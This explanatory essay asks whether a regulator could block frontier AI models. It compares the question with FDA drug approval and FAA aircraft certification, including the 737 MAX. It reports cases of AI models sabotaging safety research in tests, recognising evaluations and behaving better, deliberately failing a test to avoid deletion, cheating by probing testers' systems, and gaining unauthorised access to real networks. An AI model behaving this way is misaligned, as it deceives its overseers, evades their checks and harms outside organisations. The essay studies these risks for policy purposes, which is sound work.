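By the late 1980s, companies typically waited more than two years for an FDA decision. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviews and hire more staff, in return for meeting deadlines. Reviews became faster and took fewer rounds, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*.

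Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They called this an extreme upper bound because they had blamed the act for every withdrawal and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

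But the estimate of harm relied on voluntary reports to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. One drug could overturn the result. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Even if only a tenth of the lower number died, and each lost ten years of life, the total loss would be 88,000 years. The FDA might have approved Vioxx without the act, so the act may not be responsible for this harm. Even so, nobody can be confident that faster reviews did more good than harm without deciding how much of Vioxx's harm to attribute to them.

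The deadlines may also have distorted decisions. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that approvals clustered in the two months before a deadline. Harvard Magazine reports that companies later withdrew these drugs three times as often as drugs approved at other times. The rushed drugs didn't seem to be inherently riskier. FDA officials disputed the data, but Carpenter's group found a similar pattern in another study in 2012.

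That finding is relevant to two changes the FDA made in 2025. In April it cut about 3,500 positions, affecting more than one in six employees, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. In June it announced vouchers that promise some companies a decision within one or two months. Fewer reviewers with shorter deadlines will probably make more mistakes of both kinds.

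### How strict should a drug trial be?

By convention, a drug trial succeeds only if a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of doing as well. The limit is the same for mild and deadly diseases. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated which limit would harm patients' health least.

They measured damage on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set the damage to each patient from approving a useless drug at *c*₁ = 0.07, based on the average harm from medical treatment in the United States. The damage to each patient from refusing a drug that works, *c*₂, is the severity of the disease with existing treatments, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer.

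In the trial, *n* patients take the drug and another *n* don't. The result is a score, which is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical size of a chance difference. A useless drug scores 0 on average. A drug with the benefit that Montazerhodjat and Lo assume scores *d* = ⅛√(*n*/2) on average. The regulator approves any drug that scores above a cut-off, λ. Raising λ prevents some false approvals but causes some false refusals, and the best cut-off is where the two effects balance. If the drug is as likely to work as not, that happens at

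λ = *d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*d*

The best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group, so *d* is about 2.83. The ratio *c*₂/*c*₁ is about 10, and its natural logarithm is 2.32. The cut-off is therefore 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.60. A useless drug beats that about 27.5% of the time. (The paper's unrounded figures give 27.9%.)

| Cut-off in the same trial | Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of refusing a drug that works | Expected loss per 1,000 patients (one death = 1) |
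|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96, the usual standard | 2.5% | 19% | 69 |
| 0.60, the best for pancreatic cancer | 27.5% | 1.3% | 14 |

For pancreatic cancer, the usual standard does almost five times as much damage, because it refuses too many drugs that could help dying patients. The result is the opposite for prostate cancer, whose average severity is only 0.05, less than the assumed harm from a useless drug. The best limit there is 1.2%. The published version of the paper (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

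These results depend on the assumption that a drug is as likely to work as not. A looser limit might itself lower those odds by encouraging companies to test weaker drugs. But if only one candidate in ten worked, the best limit for the same pancreatic cancer trial would fall to about 8.5%, which is still more than three times the usual limit.

The FDA moved a little in this direction in January 2026, when it issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which let researchers combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that the first approach in the guidance still bases a trial's design on the rate of false approvals.

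### The mistakes that nobody investigates

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said Congress had held more hearings criticising approvals than the agency could count, but he couldn't find one about a failure to approve a drug. Officials in that position learn that delay is safer for them than approval. According to Asterisk magazine, Carpenter argues that the FDA's power rests on its reputation with the public, Congress, companies and scientists. An agency that depends on its reputation has good reason to fear mistakes that those groups can see.

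For example, Seidman writes that the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, largely because one official who could block them thought there were already enough. The pharmacologist William Wardell made the downside of drug approval easier to see by comparing the drugs available in Britain and the United States. He also asked British doctors about the drugs Americans couldn't get, and they considered them important. By 1974 he thought the FDA had improved markedly.

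False refusals also become visible when patients organise. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Four years later the agency created accelerated approval, which lets it approve some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as blood test results. In 2025 it began publishing many of its rejection letters, so outsiders can now check some of its refusals.

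With AI, the opposite bias could make the regulator too lenient. The owner of a refused frontier model would know exactly what it had lost and could afford to complain, whereas victims often couldn't trace their harm to a model. The regulator would then hear far more about its false refusals than about its false approvals.

### How an airliner gets its certificate

The US government began certifying aircraft designs in 1927, more than a decade before the FDA could block a drug. The aircraft industry had wanted federal rules because the public didn't trust flying. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing all 128 people on board, and military jets hit two more airliners in the spring of 1958. Congress responded with the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which put safety rules, certification and air traffic control under one new agency, now the FAA. These crashes were mainly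 failures of traffic control, so they are weak evidence on whether the government should approve aircraft designs.

An airliner's design needs a type certificate, the factory needs a production certificate, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. To get the type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and how it will show that the design meets them. It then analyses the design, tests parts on the ground and flies prototypes, and FAA pilots make their own test flights. Engineers also work out what would happen if each system failed. Each kind of failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or once in about 330 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

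After an aircraft type is approved, manufacturers and airlines report defects. The FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type, and it can locate them all, so recalls are much more effective for airliners than for drugs or published AI weights.

Flying has become far safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying on each flight in 1968–1977 and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–2022. Certification probably helped, but so did better engines, pilot training, traffic control and accident investigations, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

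### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some of this work on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. By November 2016, the agency had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

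The MAX was an update of a design from the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The first version needed two kinds of sensor reading to switch on, and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now set it off. Key FAA officials didn't know about the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

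Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Congressional investigators later found that Boeing hadn't told the FAA about this.

MCAS brought down a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In December the agency estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA did so on 13 March, after most other regulators, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

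The FAA had the power to block the MAX throughout, but before the first crash it lacked the information to use that power well. After the crash it had a worrying estimate, but still judged that a repair could wait a few months. By then hundreds of these aircraft were in service, so grounding them was much more expensive than refusing a certificate would have been.

Approval rules may also have influenced the design. An updated aircraft has to meet fewer new requirements than an entirely new one, which gave Boeing a reason to keep modifying the old 737. This is another case of the bias towards old products that Huber described.

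### What changed after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but under tighter rules. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. The FAA must review critical design features before delegating their certification, and must approve the individual employees who check designs on its behalf. Managers who pressure those employees can be fined.

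In February 2024 an expert group created by the act found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but hadn't eliminated them. In January, a panel blew out of a new MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts. Nobody died. US accident investigators blamed both Boeing's supervision of its factory and the FAA's oversight. The design met the rules, so a stricter review of it wouldn't have prevented the accident.

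Certification has also slowed. The MAX 7, the smallest version, first flew in March 2018 and still had no certificate at the end of 2025.

After the 2024 accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In September 2025 it again let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates itself, every other week. In January 2026 the agency announced a reorganisation that included one office to manage safety risks across all its work.

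### When outsiders bear the risk

A 27.5% chance of approving a useless drug is defensible because a patient who takes a risky cancer drug also stands to benefit from it, and has agreed to the risk on a doctor's advice. If a useless product also did the same harm to ten outsiders for every user, *c*₁ would be 0.77, and the best limit on the chance of approving it, for the same trial, would drop to about 7%. Even that might be too high, since the outsiders haven't agreed to the risk.

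The tests would have to change too. Clinical trials follow the people who take a drug, so they can easily miss harm to everyone else. For example, overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, which then infect people who never took the drugs. A trial that measures whether an antibiotic cured its patients won't detect this.

Aircraft certification mostly protects passengers, but it directly addresses one harm to third parties, noise. Since 1969 the FAA has set noise limits that new jet designs must meet to get a certificate. Engineers measure the noise with microphones at set points on the ground as the aircraft takes off and lands. People who live near airports, including those in other countries where the aircraft flies, therefore get some protection before the first sale.

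The FDA has also acted against a drug to protect people who weren't taking it. Poultry farmers were giving chickens the antibiotic enrofloxacin, and the agency concluded that this was breeding resistant bacteria that made people ill. In October 2000 it proposed withdrawing the drug's approval. The manufacturer, Bayer, contested the proposal, and farmers could keep using the drug until September 2005.

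## Can regulators judge an AI model well enough to block it?

Drug and aircraft regulators built their vetoes around products they could identify and tests they understood. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell asked whether the same approach would work for frontier AI models and listed six conditions that make drug approval workable.

| Condition | How drug regulation meets it |
|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law defines a new drug, and every pill contains the same molecule |
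| Identifiable firms | Research is costly and companies want patents, so regulators usually know who is developing what |
| Tests that measure the risk | Researchers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it does |
| Testing that outsiders can observe | Companies need the FDA's permission to test a drug on people, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part |
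| Development that outsiders can observe | An unapproved drug is hard to sell, partly because health insurers won't pay for it |
| An industry of manageable size | Few companies work on any one disease, and doctors control prescriptions |

Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met these conditions yet, though they didn't think the obstacles were permanent. Outsiders can now see somewhat more of what the companies do, but the risk has become harder to measure in important ways.

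### Which product would the regulator approve?

An AI model can change after a regulator has tested it, and so can the software it is connected to. The developer can update a hosted model overnight. A customer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and this can add a skill or weaken its refusals. A customer can also connect the model to other software, such as a web browser or a program that runs its commands. A model that could only answer questions when the regulator tested it might, at worst, explain how to attack a hospital's network. Once somebody lets it run commands, it may be able to carry out the attack itself.

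It is hard to say when a changed model becomes a new product. Requiring approval for every update would overwhelm the regulator with trivial applications. But if only newly trained models needed approval, a developer could make large changes to an existing model without review, much as Boeing made the 737 MAX's MCAS software more powerful without key FAA officials knowing.

Evidence about an AI model's risks is harder to combine than evidence about a drug's. A regulator can add up side effects across thousands of patients because they all take the same molecule. An AI model's users run different versions with different tools and instructions, so a regulator may learn little about the risk at one company from an accident at another.

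Safeguards are also part of the product, and they can fail unnoticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (automatic filters) against chemical and biological misuse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A regulator that had approved a model partly because of that filter would have been wrong about how well the model was protected.

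Regulators could approve a model only for stated conditions of use. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on the FAA's certification of aircraft designs, would give each approved model a "deployment card" listing where and how the developer may deploy it and which safeguards must stay in place. The card would define what the regulator had approved, but someone would still have to check that the safeguards worked.

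### A few firms that outsiders can barely see

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the conditions about firms. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and *Certified Safe* counts this among the main reasons to expect approval to work. Carpenter and Ezell thought costs might keep the industry small, but warned that cheaper training methods could let in many smaller organisations that are less able to follow the rules.

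The company that deploys a model is often not the one that built it. A firm that sells software to hospitals might choose which tools the model can use and monitor its use, but know too little about the model to test it properly. The regulator may therefore have to supervise both companies.

Large training runs are difficult to hide because they need big data centres and a lot of electricity. Companies that rent out computing power could report them. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power, so such checks would have missed the $200 experiment that removed a Meta model's safeguards.

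What happens inside the companies is much harder to see. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI developers with American banks, on which regulators collect hundreds or thousands of figures every quarter. Government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing of AI still takes place inside the developers.

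Outside evaluators' access to AI companies improved during 2026. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had four researchers spend 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic has also said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access depends on company policy and that these evaluators have far less independence than bank examiners.

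Anthropic could also limit what METR published, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. A regulator with legal powers could avoid part of this conflict by reading the evidence in confidence, as drug regulators do with trade secrets.

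The legal power to require tests doesn't guarantee that companies will run them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

### Measuring what a model can do

Carpenter and Ezell thought measurement was perhaps the greatest obstacle, because drug approval depends on large samples and well-defined risks. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. (With no cases among *n* patients, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) The calculation is useful because researchers know which harm to count, can recognise it, and can recruit patients reasonably like those who will take the drug later.

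Cyber capability is easier to test than most AI risks. Testers can build a network, tell a model to break into it, and repeat the test to calculate a success rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with simulated company networks, including one that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in every completed run. A regulator can conclude from that result that the model would be useful to criminals if it had no safeguards, even without a theory of machine intelligence.

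Even in these tests, a high score may not reflect the skill that testers wanted to measure, because models sometimes cheat. In one cyber test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because its monitor may miss some attempts.

Tests also become too easy. When a model completes every task, testers learn only that it is at least as capable as the tasks require. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research had reached this point by August 2026. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported the same general problem in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

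A model that passes a test for a dangerous ability has shown that ability, so the result can justify blocking it even if the test has become too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. The regulator also has to judge whether the developer's safeguards would keep criminals from using the ability, and it can test them by paying skilled people to try to get past them.

### Measuring what a model would choose to do

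Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. To estimate that risk, a regulator needs to know both what the model can do and what it would try to do. The main worry is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between being unable to put probabilities on the things that might go wrong and being unable to list them all. Testers tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Before 2008, for example, financial regulators' stress tests of American mortgage companies didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

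AISI has tried to measure one kind of misalignment directly. In Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company while testers watched for sabotage of safety research. In later tests, AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage already under way. The rate was 7% for Claude Mythos Preview, 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7.

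Nobody knows how to turn a figure like 7% into a probability of disaster. The zero for Opus 4.7 is not much easier to interpret, because a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and AISI says its method might miss this. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warned in November that scores can also shift with small choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended.

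Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. She added that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how far experts can currently get with this evidence. In the report, published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low previously. It argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment was unlikely, and that its precautions would probably stop some of the harm if those judgements were wrong.

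In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

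The review was fairly light. The researchers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. In November, METR had much more access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict on a different danger, that AI might take over AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

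A regulator could reasonably approve a model because it was too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if it were misaligned. METR had given limited capabilities as part of its reason for agreeing with Anthropic a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But this argument weakens as models become more capable. Once a model could cause a catastrophe, approval would have to depend on its alignment and safeguards, and METR found the evidence for those inadequate.

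### When the model suspects a test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model might behave better during a test because it detects that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

That figure alone doesn't show that the model could distinguish tests from real work, since a model that labelled everything a test would score just as high. Earlier results are more worrying. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified AISI's evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers can't rely on its output to identify which results to distrust.

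There is also evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers remove a model's awareness of being tested and decreases when they add it. A model may therefore do well partly because the test looked artificial.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. Their test catches 90% of misaligned models that don't recognise it, and harmless models always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

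(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1%

Now suppose a misaligned model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves perfectly. The test catches only 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of misaligned models, so after a pass the chance is still

(0.1 × 0.82) / (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 8.4%

If a harmful release is twenty times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold is 5%, so the regulator should approve the model in the first case and refuse it in the second, even though the model passed the same test in both.

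A model that recognizes one artificial scenario as a test will probably recognize similar ones, and in that case passing ten tests is little more evidence of alignment than passing one. If the model's recognition of each test were independent, ten tests would catch about 86% of misaligned models.

A model that recognises a test can also hide its abilities. IAPS describes one that worked out all the correct answers but deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Such behaviour could undermine METR's conclusion, which relied on the models' limited capabilities. Anthropic's report lists as limitations that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

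Apollo Research (2026), which also evaluates AI models, wants outside testers to have "white-box" access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Testers could then suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether it still behaved well. This is probably the most promising remedy, but according to the FAR.AI talk, attempts to fix the problem may make this awareness harder to detect without making it less common.

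Regulators who can't trust tests before release may not be able to rely on catching bad behaviour afterwards either. Companies often use one AI model to check another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

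### What happens before public release?

A developer can use a model for months before the public gets it. In a reply to a critic, included in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Until then, a limited group of partners used them for cyber defence. The delay probably protected outsiders, but a regulator who could block only general release would have had no say over what staff and partners did in those four months. In July, the company's most capable model overall was one it used only internally.

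AISI's leaders raised the same issue in a letter to the British prime minister, published on 30 November. According to Inc. Russia, they warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Undetected mistakes in AI-assisted research could also affect the next generation of models.

An AI model can harm outsiders during testing, before its public release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it when it first searched about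 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August. No approval rule that applied at public release would have prevented these break-ins. A regulator that required more tests would also have to make sure that the tests were secure.

Blocking a model's deployment also doesn't prevent its theft. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug can sit on a company's shelf with little risk that someone will steal and misuse it. An unreleased model, however, remains a danger as long as someone could copy its weights. They therefore ask whether governments should require approval for large training runs, or for running the data centres that store such models.

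Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, suggests that evaluators regularly assess the most capable models within each company, perhaps every quarter, instead of using public release as the main checkpoint. She told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that companies have extremely strong commercial reasons to launch fast, so any testing or approval before release could easily be rushed.

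Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already voluntarily taken part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they were using internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic's own policy also calls for a company-wide risk report every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Toner's schedule fits the danger better than a single check at launch, and it gives a company less reason to rush the evaluators. But an assessment amounts to a veto only if somebody can order the company to restrict a model it uses only internally. A company could also finish a model and start using it just after the evaluators leave. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring permission before any training run above a certain size and monitoring the training itself. That would cover internal use and theft, but the first decision would depend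 on forecasts about a model that doesn't exist yet.

### What could regulators act on now?

Carpenter and Ezell think governments could overcome some of these obstacles through experience. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The 1906 law allowed federal officials to inspect and remove drugs only after they had reached the market, and the later veto depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Regulators also learned which early signs, such as tumour growth, could be used in place of final outcomes. AI regulators could start with registration and incident reports, and use what they learned to define the product and improve the tests. In time they might find similarly useful early signs of catastrophic risk.

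Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this approach has a limit. A government can't learn from a disaster it can't recover from, so the worst risks may call for strict rules before the evidence is good. But they also warn against imposing the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

Regulators already have enough evidence about cyber capability to block a model or require better safeguards. Tests show what the model can do, and a second team can repeat them if the developer disputes the result.

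When testing for the risk of losing control of a model, a regulator has good grounds to block one that fails, for example by repeatedly sabotaging its developer's work, but much weaker grounds to approve one because it passed. Nobody can currently prove that a highly capable model is safe, so a regulator that required developers to prove it would have to refuse every such model. If the regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous before blocking it, it would approve nearly all of them. A more practical option is to approve a model for limited uses, with tools and safeguards that inspectors have checked, and to keep the power to withdraw approval.

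## How would a veto over AI models be designed?

Legislators designing a government veto over dangerous AI models have to decide which companies it covers, which dangers count, who runs the tests, how much proof is enough, and what happens if the agency never answers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, describes a licensing option, under which a developer would need a licence to deploy a new frontier model widely and would keep it only while meeting safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be excessive for the models of the time and would make sense only if AI came to threaten public safety on a large scale.

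By June 2026 Amodei thought that time had come. Anthropic's framework is the most useful text to work through because it gives specific numbers and lists, although the rules would cover Anthropic itself. The framework is less firm than Amodei's essay, in which he calls on governments to block or reverse unsafe releases. In the framework, Anthropic lists several ways to "block or deter" such models, doesn't choose between them, and suggests that governments could start with a lighter version. Amodei also uses the softer phrase "block or deter" in his own list of proposals. Since fines are a deterrent, a government could adopt the mildest version of the framework without having a veto.

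### Companies or models?

Anthropic would cover developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ operations (roughly, additions and multiplications) to train, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data, so a model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above the same threshold pose systemic risk, while the 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold ten times higher, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

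The money test exempts universities and small companies, but it would also let a start-up that spends $400 million a year and earns very little release any model.

Regulators like to count operations because a company can estimate the number before training starts. But the number needed for a given ability keeps falling. *Certified Safe* points out that in late 2023 a model with 7 billion weights outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations today and the requirement halves every year. In three years it would take 10²⁵, and after that a company could build a model with the ability without crossing Anthropic's threshold.

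Anthropic accepts this, and would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year and perhaps switch to a threshold based on what models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so the threshold rises automatically as the best systems improve. But a model that falls outside this definition is as dangerous as it was before, unless its potential victims have improved their defences in the meantime.

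*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends a more radical answer, which is to stop using models as the trigger. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. o1 did better than earlier models largely because it used more computing power to answer each question, which a count of training operations ignores. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a 2024 California bill.

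Even the count of training operations is open to argument, because it could include or leave out operations lost when a training run crashes and restarts, and those another model used to write the training data. Companies would have reason to choose whichever count kept them just under the threshold. A law triggered directly by dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because it would give developers a reason not to look for them.

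Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on this kind of research, and regulate its overall conduct. They compare AI developers to banks. If a bank becomes careless, its existing financial products can become riskier, whereas a drug maker's carelessness doesn't affect pills it has already made. Some dangers come from the company as a whole rather than from any one model. A company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might have a highly capable model with no secret information about pathogens and a much weaker model that has some. The two could be dangerous together, and a regulator that examined each model separately would miss this.

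Companies could try to avoid a rule for big spenders by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but American courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat subsidiaries as one company, and with so few frontier developers the split would be easy to spot. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, the rule won't cover the people building them, and they admit they have no very good answer to it.

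Regulating companies rather than individual models works better for inspection than for blocking releases. An inspector can ask about everything a company is doing without defining a "new model", but an order to block has to identify what the company may not release. Anthropic's framework partly avoids this problem, because one of its remedies bans a developer from deploying *any* further covered model until it has corrected its violations.

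### Which dangers count?

The framework covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development where it could make the other three worse. Amodei insists that the power to block must go no further. Fraud, fake sexual images and lost jobs can also hurt people who never bought the model, but they would not justify a veto.

*Certified Safe* would have the regulator check for bias and misinformation as well as catastrophic harm. That would protect more people from more harms, but it would also let an official refuse a model because of what it wrote about an election. A short list of physical dangers would leave much less room for such refusals, though nobody could then block a model for a danger that legislators didn't think of. Anthropic expects the list to change as people learn more, so someone would need authority to change it.

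In October 2026 the company circulated a draft bill in Congress that set a higher bar for blocking a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls, and the bill does not list automated research as a source.

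The word "imminent" could cause more trouble than the numbers. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the attack may still be a year away, because the attacker has to obtain materials and learn to use them. But the government loses its chance to act once the weights are published. A judge who read "imminent" strictly would wait until the attack was close, when no order could prevent it.

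A veto also needs a baseline against which to measure a model's risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* would count an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk above what people could do without it. This test is sensible for a single model but awkward for a series of them. Once one developer has released a model that can hack into hospitals, equally capable models from rivals add little risk. Anthropic's framework includes an equal-treatment option under which the agency would hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standard. An agency that followed both rules would have to restrict the first model before it could object to the second.

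### Who tests the model?

Under the framework, each developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would get the latest risk report unredacted, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review, including whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk and whether the developer had redacted too much. Evaluators would have to protect trade secrets and national security information, but could otherwise mostly publish what they liked. METR didn't have that freedom when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

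Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which developers hire the most lenient evaluators. Suppose half the evaluators catch 80% of dangerous models and the other half catch 30%. If developers with something to hide can pick their evaluator, they will pick from the lenient half, and evaluators will catch 30% of dangerous models. Assigning evaluators at random would raise that to 55%. Refusing to license the lenient half would raise it to 80%, but only if the licensing body could identify them.

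The framework suggests ratings, licences, a common industry fund to pay evaluators, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases. The October bill has looser payment rules. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, CNA reports. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an evaluator that wants next year's contract would still have a reason to favour the developer.

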